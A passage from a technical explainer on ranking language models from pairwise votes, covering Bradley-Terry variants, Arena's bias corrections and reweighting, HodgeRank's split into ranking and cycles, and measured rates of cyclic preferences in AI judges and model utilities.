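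They report that this reduced errors on ties by two orders of magnitude, but their tables show a much smaller gain. On the data used for fitting, the typical error in a pair's number of ties fell about sixfold, from 103.5 with the original Rao–Kupper model to 16.8 with 20 factors per model. On held-out data, using 10 factors halved the error from 67.4 to 32.1, but with 20 the model was fitting noise and the error was 66.4. The highest-ranked chatbots kept much the same positions under all the methods, while lower-ranked ones moved more.

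Recent evaluations have not settled on one way to handle ties. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) ranks models both with half-wins and with Davidson's model. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models generate hypotheses, also uses Davidson's model. Its AI judge can call an answer "better", which counts as 0.75 of a win, or "significantly better", which counts as a full win, so the data partly reflect how strong each preference is.

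### Adding other influences to the fit

Statisticians know the Bradley-Terry model as a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote is a row of data with a 1 in the column for one model, a −1 in the column for the other and zeros elsewhere, and the strengths are the regression coefficients. An analyst can add columns for anything else that might influence the vote:

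*p*(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ(i) − θ(j) + βz))).

Here z describes the circumstances of the vote, and β is their effect, which the regression estimates together with the strengths. To correct for a preference for the left-hand answer, for example, z is 1 if model i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. If the left-hand answer wins 52% of votes between equal models, β is 0.08, or 14 Elo points. The leaderboard reports only the strengths, not β.

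Arena needed this correction in 2026. In March it began turning 10% of its direct chats, where a user talks to one chosen model, into comparisons between two random models. Arena found that these votes favoured the model on the left, and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the conversation. When it started counting the votes on May 12, it added a column for each bias. Style control works the same way, with columns for features such as an answer's length.

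The regression can separate an influence from a model's strength only if the influence varies across the votes involving that model. A model appears sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so the regression can estimate the effect of position. But a model always has the same developer, so any general prejudice for or against that developer becomes part of the model's score. Using a single β also means assuming that the influence is equally large for every model.

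Arena's extended model also treats an AI agent's strength as the sum of separate strengths for its language model, its tools and the software framework that connects them. An agent's result is then evidence about each part, and the regression can rank tools as well as models.

### Arena-Rank and uneven sampling

The current Arena leaderboards run on Arena-Rank, an open-source package that LMArena released to replace the original research project's unmaintained code. It fits the Bradley-Terry model with optional extra columns, calculates confidence intervals from a formula and runs more than 30 times faster than the old code. In the example on its page, *Arena-Rank* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,124 points and an earlier preview 1,098, so the newer version should win about 54% of votes between them.

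Anyone can run the code, but Arena publishes only a fraction of its votes. It also filters votes before fitting the model. In July 2025 it reported that removing excess copies of very common prompts cut about 10% of all votes, and that a language model flagged up to another 4% because the user had tried to find out which models were answering.

The package also reweights the votes, which matters because some pairs have far more of them than others. Uneven sampling would affect only the precision of the scores if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, but it changes what the scores estimate if the model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it was compared. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge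 Theory* (2026) describes estimates from cyclic data as moving towards the closest approximation that has no cycles. Which approximation is closest depends on those weights.

Suppose again that C and A receive 300 votes instead of 100, still split 60–40, while the other two pairs keep 100 each. The fit now places C 10 points above B and B 10 points above A. The win rates haven't changed, but the ranking has reversed because the fit gives the most weight to the pair with the most votes.

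Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair of models appears. If each of the 300 votes between C and A counts as a third of a vote, the fit returns to the order A, B, C with gaps of 23 points. Chiang and colleagues set out the principle in 2024, defining a model's score as the solution to the fitting problem when all pairs are equally common, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is true. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) similarly defines scores as those that most closely match the log-odds of all the pairs.

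According to Arena's rules, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however Arena chooses which models to show. This is true only for scores defined by giving every pair of models equal weight. That convention is reasonable, but a company choosing between the five best models may care little about how they do against the weakest. Adding or retiring models also changes the set of pairs, and therefore the scores that the fit is meant to estimate.

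Reweighting can't help with pairs that have no votes, either. Chiang and colleagues' argument requires every pair to have some chance of selection. In the September 2024 data that Ameli and colleagues used, only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs had ever been compared. For the other 58%, the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve to estimate the result from indirect comparisons. In Tang and colleagues' five-player example, the two players whom the ratings put in the wrong order had also never played each other.

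Weighting every pair equally also makes the scores noisier. If one pair has 10 votes and another has 1,000, each vote on the first pair counts 100 times as much, so a few chance results can move the scores. When Arena introduced the new weights, its confidence intervals became wider and more models shared the same rank.

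## HodgeRank: splitting comparison data into a ranking and cycles

Bradley-Terry gives A, B and C the same scores whether their votes run in a circle or form an almost perfect ranking. HodgeRank also produces scores, but it keeps the part of the data that the scores don't explain and measures its size. Jiang, Lim and colleagues developed it in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008; journal version 2011) for data such as Netflix film ratings, where most viewers have rated only a few films. The name comes from Hodge theory, a branch of geometry, but on a network of comparisons the method requires only least squares, the technique used to fit a line through a scatter of points.

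### Gradient, curl and harmonic flow

HodgeRank treats each link in the comparison graph as a flow from winner to loser, with the margin as its size. If A beat B by 70 votes to 30, a flow of 0.40 runs from A to B. HodgeRank then splits the flows into a part that a ranking can explain and a part that runs in cycles.

The first part is the *gradient flow*, in which each model has a score and every margin is the difference between two scores. If we think of the scores as heights, a walk around any loop of models goes up as much as down, so the margins around the loop sum to zero.

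The rest of the flow circulates, entering and leaving each model in equal amounts, so it gives no model an overall advantage. *Curl flow* circulates around triangles, which are sets of three models with votes in all three pairings. *Harmonic flow* circulates around longer loops that do not break up into triangles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, with no votes between A and C or between B and D. The graph has no triangles, so this circulation is harmonic. If A and C also had votes between them, the loop would divide into the triangles A–B–C and A–C–D, and the circulation would count as curl. A graph with votes for every pair has no harmonic flow.

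Jiang and colleagues suggest, loosely, that curl is a reason to doubt the order of closely ranked items, while harmonic flow is a reason to doubt the ranking as a whole. For example, gourmets' preferences might be cyclic among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all gourmets prefer the second group to the first. But a triangle can also join the first, middle and last models on a board, and when every pair has votes, all circulation is curl, even among models ranked far apart. An analyst therefore has to look at individual triangles to find where the cycles lie. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, see no fundamental difference between triangles and longer loops and treat both as cyclic.

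In symbols, let Y(i,j) be the margin of model i over model j and w(i,j) the number of votes between them. HodgeRank picks the scores s that minimise

Σ w(i,j) [ s(i) − s(j) − Y(i,j) ]²,

where the sum runs over all pairs with votes. At the minimum, every model i satisfies

Σ w(i,j) [ s(i) − s(j) ] = Σ w(i,j) Y(i,j),

with both sums running over its opponents j. This resembles the Bradley-Terry condition on wins: each model's predicted surplus of wins over losses equals its actual surplus. The circulating remainder on each link is

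r(i,j) = Y(i,j) − [ s(i) − s(j) ].

The curl of a triangle is Y(i,j) + Y(j,k) + Y(k,i). It is zero for a pure gradient flow because each score is added once and subtracted once.

The gradient and circulating parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up as in Pythagoras's theorem:

Σ w Y² = Σ w [ s(i) − s(j) ]² + Σ w r².

The *cyclic share* is the last term divided by the total. It is 0 when scores reproduce every margin and 1 when they explain nothing. Jiang and colleagues call the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. The computation is fast because it only requires solving a set of linear equations, whereas finding the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons quickly becomes infeasible as the number of items grows.

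### The three-model example

In the example, every pair has 100 votes, so a model's score is the sum of its margins divided by three. A's margins are +0.40 against B and −0.20 against C, so its score is +0.067. B scores 0 and C scores −0.067.

| Pairing | Margin | Explained by scores | Circulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +0.400 | +0.067 | +0.333 |
| B over C | +0.400 | +0.067 | +0.333 |
| C over A | +0.200 | −0.133 | +0.333 |
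| Sum of squares | 0.360 | 0.027 | 0.333 |

A circular flow of one third remains on every link, so cycles account for 0.333/0.360, or 93%, of the squared flow. HodgeRank ranks the models A, B, C, as Bradley-Terry does, but also shows that this ranking explains only the remaining 7%.

The other set of votes from the previous section has no cycle, with splits of 53–47, 53–47 and 57–43. It gives the same scores of +0.067, 0 and −0.067, but its cyclic share is only 0.5%.

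A large cyclic share makes a cycle likely but does not prove that there is one. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by 70 to 30, there is no cycle, but the cyclic share is still 11%, because under additive scores A would beat C by a wider margin than it beats B. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) explains that majorities form a cycle only when the cyclic part outweighs the gradient part.

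Conversely, the number of cycles does not measure their strength. Three competitors that beat one another in a circle 51% of the time form one cycle, and so do three that win 99% of the time. On the log-odds scale, Strang and colleagues give a cyclic component of 0.07 for the first cycle and 7.96 for the second. When the win rates around the circle are 99%, 99% and 49%, there is no cycle, yet the component is 5.29.

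### Margins or log-odds

HodgeRank works with any measure of preference that changes sign when the two models swap places. Jiang and colleagues list both the margin and the log-odds. Strang and colleagues use log-odds and show that the cyclic part is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry formula fits every pairing, so the cyclic share measures Bradley-Terry's misfit. With raw margins, data that fit Bradley-Terry perfectly can look slightly cyclic. If A is 400 Elo points above B and B is 400 above C, the margins are 0.82 for A over B, 0.82 for B over C and 0.98 for A over C, and the cyclic part makes up 6% of the squared flow.

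The choice makes little difference to the three-model example. Log-odds give a cyclic share of 92% and gaps of 26 Elo points, compared with 23 from Bradley-Terry. It matters more for lopsided results, because a model that wins 10 out of 10 votes has infinite log-odds but a margin of 1.

Margins also cause a problem when there is only one verdict per pair, as when an AI judge compares each pair of answers once, because every margin is then +1 or −1. A judge that ranks *m* answers with perfect consistency still produces a cyclic share of (*m* − 2)/(3*m*), which is 30% for 20 answers, because the differences between scores cannot all equal 1. *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice* (2021) applies HodgeRank to people's rankings of members of their community, partly because the method assumes nothing about how errors are distributed, but notes that the method treats such verdicts as quantities. Sargsyan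 (2026), in *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts*, objects to converting orderings into numbers this way.

For single verdicts, a count of circular triangles is easier to interpret. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) bases its consistency score for AI judges on such a count and describes the score as a summary of curl. A judge with no circular triangles gets a perfect score of 1, even though its HodgeRank cyclic share may be 30%.

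### Weights and missing pairs

Weighting each pair by its number of votes gives well-measured margins more influence, but, as with Bradley-Terry, tripling the votes between C and A reverses the order. The scores become −0.029 for A, 0 for B and +0.029 for C. Jiang and colleagues do not require these weights, and equal weights restore the earlier scores.

Missing pairs can hide a cycle. If nobody had compared C with A, scores of +0.4, 0 and −0.4 would fit the other two margins exactly, and the cyclic share would fall from 93% to zero. Singh and Davidov prove that if the comparison graph is a tree, with only one path between any two models, the remainder is always zero and no test based on it can detect a misfit. A low cyclic share is therefore reassuring only if the graph contains many loops.

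Strang and colleagues find that the common practice of filling the gaps with random results creates the opposite error, making competition look more cyclic than it is. This happens because each new link adds a loop without adding a model.

Benchmarks with answer keys have no missing comparisons, but they cannot test how well HodgeRank handles cycles. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, compared 72 ranking methods on 20 models that each attempted every question 80 times. On two of the mathematics benchmarks, HodgeRank reproduced the ranking by accuracy exactly. This was guaranteed, because a model "beats" another in this setting by solving a question that the other fails. If questions that both models solve or both fail count as ties, each margin equals the difference between the two models' accuracies, so the margins have no cyclic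 component.

### How much of the cyclic share is noise

Even if scores describe the true margins perfectly, margins estimated from a finite number of votes will be slightly off in each pairing, and the errors will not cancel around every loop. Strang and colleagues calculate how much apparent cyclic flow this produces. A connected graph with *m* models and *E* compared pairs has *m* − 1 independent score differences and *E* − *m* + 1 independent loops. If the errors in the flows are independent with variance σ², they add on average (*m* − 1)σ² to the squared gradient flow and (*E* − *m* + 1)σ² to the squared cyclic flow.

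When every pair has votes, a fraction 1 − 2/*m* of the noise therefore looks cyclic. This fraction is a third for 3 models and 90% for 20, and it would be 99.5% for the 427 models on Arena's text board if every pair there had votes. It rises with *m* because the number of independent loops grows faster than the number of scores.

Suppose the true margins between 20 models come entirely from scores and are typically 0.10, or 55 votes to 45. The variance of an observed margin is about one divided by the number of votes, so the expected cyclic share is roughly as follows.

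| Votes per pair | Cyclic share from noise alone |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

A cyclic share of 45% on this board is therefore not evidence of misfit with 100 votes per pair, but it would be strong evidence with 10,000.

Singh and Davidov note that Jiang and colleagues gave no formal test of whether the remainder is too large, and they supply one. Their statistic multiplies each pair's squared remainder by its number of comparisons and sums the results. If scores explain the true margins and the errors are normal, the statistic behaves like a sum of *E* − *m* + 1 squared random errors, so an analyst can simulate its distribution and check whether the observed value is unusually large.

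In the three-model example, the statistic is 100 × 0.333, or 33, compared with an average of about 1 from noise alone. With only 10 votes per pair, split 7–3, 7–3 and 6–4, the cyclic share would still be 93%, but the statistic would be only 3.3. Three identical models would produce a circulation at least that strong about one time in ten.

The theory covers numerical comparisons, such as score differences in basketball. Singh and Davidov also give a Bradley-Terry version for votes, but say it is not fully satisfactory because it does not account for votes having only two outcomes. One way to address this is to fit Bradley-Terry, use the fitted probabilities to generate many artificial tables with the same number of votes per pair, and compute the cyclic share of each. If the real table's cyclic share exceeds nearly all the artificial ones, that is evidence that Bradley-Terry fits poorly.

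What such a test can detect depends on how the votes are spread across pairs. In one simulation with 30 items, 10 comparisons per pair and two cyclic triangles, Singh and Davidov's test detected the misfit 82% of the time. Kendall and Smith's classical test, which counts circular triangles, detected it 8% of the time. In another simulation, some pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons and the rest had 2.5 on average. The full test found a single cyclic triangle only 11% of the time, because noise from the thinly sampled pairs obscured it. A version restricted to pairs with at least 10 comparisons found it 68% of the time, but the triangle lay among those pairs, and the restricted test would miss a cycle elsewhere.

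A real departure from the additive model may also be temporary. Singh and Davidov tested the model on nine seasons of American professional basketball and rejected it in every one. Teams identified as part of a cycle in one season had about a 50% chance of being identified in the next, compared with 39% for other teams, so one season's cycles predicted the next season's poorly.

### Putting the cycles into the likelihood

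HodgeRank computes scores first and leaves the analyst to deal with noise afterwards. The Bayesian intransitive Bradley-Terry model, from January 2026, does both at once. It sets the log-odds of a win to

ln( *p*(i beats j) / *p*(j beats i) ) = s(i) − s(j) + c(i,j),

where c is a circular flow, and estimates s and c together from the vote counts. A later version, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, adds terms for known features of each pairing.

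With *m* competitors there are (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2 independent circular components, far too many to estimate freely from sparse data. The model therefore uses a *horseshoe prior*, which pulls most of them close to zero but lets a component stay large when the votes strongly support it. If every component is zero, the model reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry.

The result is a probability distribution over complete tables of win rates, and the share of it on tables without a cycle is the probability that a ranking consistent with every majority exists. For the three-model example, suppose for simplicity that each win rate has a flat prior, with no shrinkage. A's win over B and B's win over C are hardly in doubt, while C's 60–40 win over A leaves about a 2% chance that most judges prefer A to C. The probability of a true cycle is therefore about 98%. The evidence against the additive model is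 much stronger, and is overwhelming, because even if A narrowly beat C, its lead would be far smaller than A's win over B and B's win over C imply.

In simulations with 10 competitors and 20 comparisons per pair, nominal 95% intervals for the log-odds in each pairing contained the true value 93% of the time with the intransitive model, but only 36% of the time with a Bayesian version of ordinary Bradley-Terry. The simulated data came from the intransitive model and included a large circular component, so the comparison shows the effect of ignoring cycles when they are strong. Ordinary Bradley-Terry's intervals for the gradient part alone had 92% coverage, close to the nominal 95%.

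They then analysed 10,693 fights among ten canaries, recorded in 1936 and 1937. About 57% of the squared log-odds flow was gradient and 43% was curl, and every sample from the fitted distribution contained a cycle. The birds' sex and mate pairings accounted for 82% of the gradient part but only 34% of the curl.

To report such results without forcing a ranking, the paper proposes sorting competitors into blocks and ordering two blocks only if every comparison between their members is credible. Under the strictest error limit, all ten canaries fell into one block. A companion graph keeps every credible pairwise result, including those that form cycles. In that graph, every male dominated more birds than any female did. The data were less decisive for nine guanacos with only 503 recorded encounters, giving a 63% probability that a consistent ranking exists.

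The method would be hard to apply to a large arena. A leaderboard with 427 models has 90,525 circular components, and the standard computation takes time proportional to the cube of that number. For pairs with no votes, the estimated win rate is an extrapolation that depends on the prior.

### What to do about a cycle

The cyclic share does not show what caused the cycles. The three-model table could come from the three groups of consistent judges in the first section, or from identical judges who each choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 60%. Both produce the same expected margins and the same cyclic share. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models' own choices, which may look inconsistent because they combine several coherent orderings.

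How to remove a cycle depends on its cause. If it comes from pooling groups with different tastes, a separate leaderboard for each group would remove it, provided the data include each judge's group. If it comes from chance, more votes will remove it. If each judge's own preferences are cyclic, neither will help.

HodgeRank can show which models are involved in a conflict, because each triangle of models has its own curl, but it cannot trace the conflict to particular voters. Sargsyan proposes a method that takes each source's own ranking of the items it has seen and lists the pairs of sources that disagree about items they share. The method is meant for sources that ought to agree, such as reviewers who have each read part of a pile of submissions, not voters with legitimately different tastes. It also needs more data from each voter than arenas usually collect, since a visitor who votes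 once has ordered only two models.

The order A, B, C depends on squaring the errors, so the decomposition doesn't justify it either. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the sum of the errors' absolute values, which makes the scores less sensitive to outliers. In the three-model example with equal weights, many sets of scores achieve the minimum sum of 1.0. Some rank the models A, B, C and others C, B, A. Choosing a winner when the majorities form a cycle requires a further rule about which votes to override.

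## How often comparisons of models and outputs form cycles

In the three-model example, most voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A leaderboard has to deal with such cycles only if they are common and persist as votes accumulate. Whether they persist depends on what causes them.

### Three sources of cycles

Random error is the simplest cause of cycles. If a judge tosses a coin for each verdict, two of the eight possible outcomes for three answers are cycles, so on average a quarter of triples are cyclic. Consistent preferences can also look cyclic when there are few votes. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time and, as Bradley-Terry then predicts, A beats C 60% of the time. With one vote per pair, the verdicts form a cycle 24% of the time. With 100 votes per pair, the majorities form a cycle about 3% of the time, and with 1,000 votes, less than once in a million.

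A single judge who weighs several qualities can also produce cycles without making any errors. Suppose the judge picks whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities. From best to worst, the answers rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on clarity. A then beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and clarity.

Pooling results across judges or prompts can create cycles in the same way as combining qualities. The first section gave an example with three groups of judges. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives one with prompts. It uses numerical scores that AI judges had given to answers from 63 systems to form 3,600 small datasets, each with one judge, seven similar systems and five questions. The scores on any one question put the seven systems in order, so they can't form a cycle. But when each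 pair of systems was compared by which one won more of the five questions, 35% of the datasets contained a cycle. With only five questions, chance in which ones were included also affects the result.

Two standard conditions describe how far a set of win rates is from a cycle. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least half the time. A cycle of majorities violates it. *Strong stochastic transitivity* also requires that i's win rate against k be at least as high as both of the other two:

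*p*(i beats k) ≥ max( *p*(i beats j), *p*(j beats k) ).

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the weak condition requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time and the strong condition at least 70%. The Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C 84% of the time.

### Cycles among single answers

Most measurements come from AI judges, because a researcher can ask them to compare every pair of answers to the same prompt. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. Two judges compared answers within four sets of three models, seeing each pair in both orders. In some sets the models were close in quality, and in others they were far apart. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the verdicts were cyclic on 4.0% of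 prompts when the models were far apart and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% for every set, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give.

Much of this cycling comes from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on prompts where the swap changed none of its verdicts, which suggests that it also weighs different qualities in different pairings. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, and so did allowing ties. Giving it a checklist of criteria helped slightly.

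Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, argue that average rates hide problems on particular inputs. Four AI judges compared summaries by eight systems for each of 30 documents, giving 56 triples of summaries per document. The table shows their results for coherence. The fourth column gives the calculated number of documents that would contain a cycle if the same number of cycles were distributed independently across all triples.

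| Judge | Cyclic triples | Documents with a cycle | Expected if independent | Worst document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% | 14.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% | 30.4% |

On other criteria, up to 67% of documents had a cycle. Because each document has 56 triples, an average of only 1% or 2% cyclic triples can produce such figures. The worst cases are more informative. For one document, 17 of Mistral's 56 triples were cyclic. The maximum for eight items is 20, so its verdicts on that document contained almost no consistent ranking. Some clustering of cycles within documents is inevitable, though, because one mistaken verdict can create several. If an otherwise consistent judge puts the worst of eight summaries above the best, that verdict alone creates six cycles.

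Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by finding the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. Compared with ranking by win rate, this moved one judge's ranking closer to the human one, moved another's further away and made no difference for the other two. Each change involved only one of the 28 pairs of systems.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three judges on long answers to questions from sources such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%. These rates are not comparable with the others, because the researchers left out triples in which one answer had already beaten both of the others, where no third verdict could create a cycle. A judge choosing at random would therefore violate transitivity in at least a third of cases, compared with a quarter if all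 triples were counted. The violation rates are also a poor guide to accuracy, since they differed threefold while all three judges agreed with human preferences on 68% or 69% of pairs.

A model whose choices often form cycles can still produce a stable ranking if it makes the same contradictory choices every time. *Can LLMs Rank?* asked three small open models which of two households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. Llama 3 8B produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen 2.5 7B produced the most cycles on three of the four, but it gave the most similar rankings when the researchers repeated the process with a new sample of pairs.

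The same study reports that the cycle rate stayed level as the number of people to rank grew, whereas a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced strengths predicts a steep fall. This is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry than it looks, because the simulation and the study varied group size differently. In the simulation, each new item extends the range of strengths, so a typical triple becomes easier to order. The study drew its smaller groups at random from the full group, so a random triple from one of them is also a random triple from the full group, and the average cycle rate would have stayed level for any judge.

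### From answers to whole models

Cycles are much rarer once the verdicts are averaged over many prompts. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models in every pairing, and none of the 1,140 triples of models was cyclic. A few cycles appeared when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers only once, in a random order. A cycle can run in one direction on one prompt and in the opposite direction on another, so the two largely cancel when averaged.

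*Game Arena* (2026) shows how such cycles disappear with more data. Eight language models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies through discussion. The full results contained no cycles. Random samples of 1,000 games contained two cycles on average, and random samples as large as the full set contained 0.05 on average.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied several voting methods to human votes from 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with 20 models. The rankings mostly matched the Elo order, but one method found a cycle among three models ranked between 12th and 20th. The dataset averaged only about 174 votes per pair, so chance could easily explain a cycle among closely matched models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena datasets for text, image generation, vision and search.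 Each dataset had a *Condorcet winner*, a model that beats every other model head to head, so no cycle affected first place.

### How the choice of baseline changes a ranking

Many benchmarks save money by comparing every model with one baseline instead of with each other. They give the baseline a 50% win rate against itself. The method is safe if strong stochastic transitivity holds, because then a better model never has a lower win rate than a worse one against any third model. If it doesn't hold, the choice of baseline can change the ranking, as in the three-model example.

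| Baseline | Win rates against the baseline | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 60%, A 50%, B 30% | C, A, B |
| B | A 70%, B 50%, C 30% | A, B, C |
| C | B 70%, C 50%, A 40% | B, C, A |

Each model comes first once, although nobody has changed a vote.

Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. The rankings varied this much even though there were no cycles among the models. However, keeping exactly the same rank is a strict test, because two neighbours trading places counts as two changes, and sampling error alone can cause such a swap.

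Their remedy is a round robin, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. They compared the resulting ranking with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. The 20 models form 190 pairs, and the correlations they report imply the following numbers of pairs in the wrong order.

| Method | Without length correction | With length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 35 | 17 |
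| Round robin | 30 | 13 |

The round robin helps, but correcting for the judge's preference for long answers helps far more. A full round robin also requires many comparisons. The researchers propose choosing each new model's opponents by a kind of binary search, which reduces the number of opponents from 20 to 5 on a board of 20. In their tests, this did almost as well as the full round robin.

### Pairwise choices as a measure of what an AI prefers

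Researchers also use forced choices to find out what a language model itself prefers, with the model as the judge and states of the world as the items. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They estimated the probability that a model's preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle. That probability fell as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest.

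The researchers then fitted Thurstone's model, which gives each outcome an average utility and its own amount of random variation. It predicted the choices of larger language models more accurately than those of smaller ones. The researchers also used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between outcomes. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan was equivalent to about ten in the United States.

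Such calculations require preferences that fit a single scale, and a low cycle rate is only weak evidence that the preferences do. Many of the 500 outcomes are so different that even an erratic judge would order most triples consistently. A model that always chose the alphabetically first option would also produce no cycles.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests the single scale more severely. Seven open models, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, compared 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers measured how far win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared the average shortfall with simulations in which each win rate depended only on the gap between two items' scores. The models'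 average shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly every case, even with the wording and the order of the options held fixed. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because *Utility Engineering* counted cycles, which violate the weak condition, while the later study tested the strong condition. Thurstone's model with unequal variation can violate the strong condition without producing a cycle. Suppose that a model's average utilities for outcomes X, Y and Z are 1, 0.5 and 0, and that its utility for X varies widely (a standard deviation of 3) while its utilities for Y and Z barely vary (0.1). It then prefers X to Y 57% of the time, Y to Z almost always, and X to Z only 63% of the time. These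 preferences fit a single order, but the strong condition requires the model to prefer X to Z nearly 100% of the time. Violations of the strong condition therefore rule out a single scale with equal variation, but only the outright cycles also count against the version with unequal variation that *Utility Engineering* used.

The later study's explanation is that a language model draws on several orderings and follows one of them each time it answers. A mixture of up to five orderings usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry scale, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas. For human answers to the same dilemmas, the mixture's largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives.

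A model can produce several orderings without having several sets of values. When ranking 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st in its main ordering and third in two others, which is confusion about a fact. The mixture also can't account for all the violations. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, it contained only one ordering, although the test had found excess violations. The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't separate multiple orderings from random errors that are correlated across items.

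### Models with more than one number per competitor

An analyst who wants to predict cyclic results can give each competitor more numbers. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed multidimensional Elo, the method that Tang and colleagues tested as Elo2k. In its simplest form, each competitor has a rating r and two further numbers, x and y:

ln( *p*(i beats j) / *p*(j beats i) ) = r(i) − r(j) + x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j).

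The last two terms change sign when the competitors swap places, as log-odds must, but their value for A against C need not equal the sum of their values for A against B and B against C. They can therefore represent the cycle in rock-paper-scissors. Ordinary Elo gives all three moves the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every matchup.

Balduzzi and colleagues tried it on results between eight Go programs, seven of them versions of AlphaGo. Three of the eight formed a cycle.

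| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) over AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three match-ups. But three numbers for each of eight programs make 24 numbers to describe 28 pairings, so a close fit to those same results is not surprising. A better test is to predict new match-ups, which *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) did for games including Go, StarCraft and simplified poker. A related method with fewer parameters predicted unseen match-ups better than both Elo and multidimensional Elo, and its advantage was largest in the more cyclic games.

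*Rank-two* models drop r and use only x and y. If y is 1 for every competitor, the log-odds reduce to x(i) − x(j), which is Bradley-Terry. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) extends the idea to single answers, giving each answer two or more numbers that depend on the prompt. The three-model example fits exactly with A at (0, 1), B at (−0.85, 0) and C at (0.41, −1). Drawn as arrows from the origin, these point in different directions around a circle, and each model beats the next one counterclockwise. Directions around a circle have no first or last, so such statistical models yield no single ranking, and how good a competitor is depends on whom it faces.

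Ranking competitors whose results form a cycle requires a rule for breaking the cycle. Liu and colleagues use the order that makes the pairwise results most probable. Finding that order is generally infeasible for large numbers of competitors, but they prove that in a rank-two model it can be found by sorting. The method adds an arrow that makes all the arrows sum to zero, then lists the competitors counterclockwise from it. In the example, the added arrow is (0.44, 0) and the order is A, B, C. This order contradicts only C's win over A, the narrowest of the three wins.

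On the 3,600 small datasets described above, a rank-two model captured 89% of the squared log-odds. Among the datasets with cycles, its lists fell short of the best possible order by 44% less than Borda count lists did. But the lists were scored on probability, which the method aims to maximize, so this doesn't show that they were better in any other sense. The rank-two approximation was cyclic in only 103 of the 1,249 datasets with cycles. The method also needs results for every pair, which large arenas don't have.

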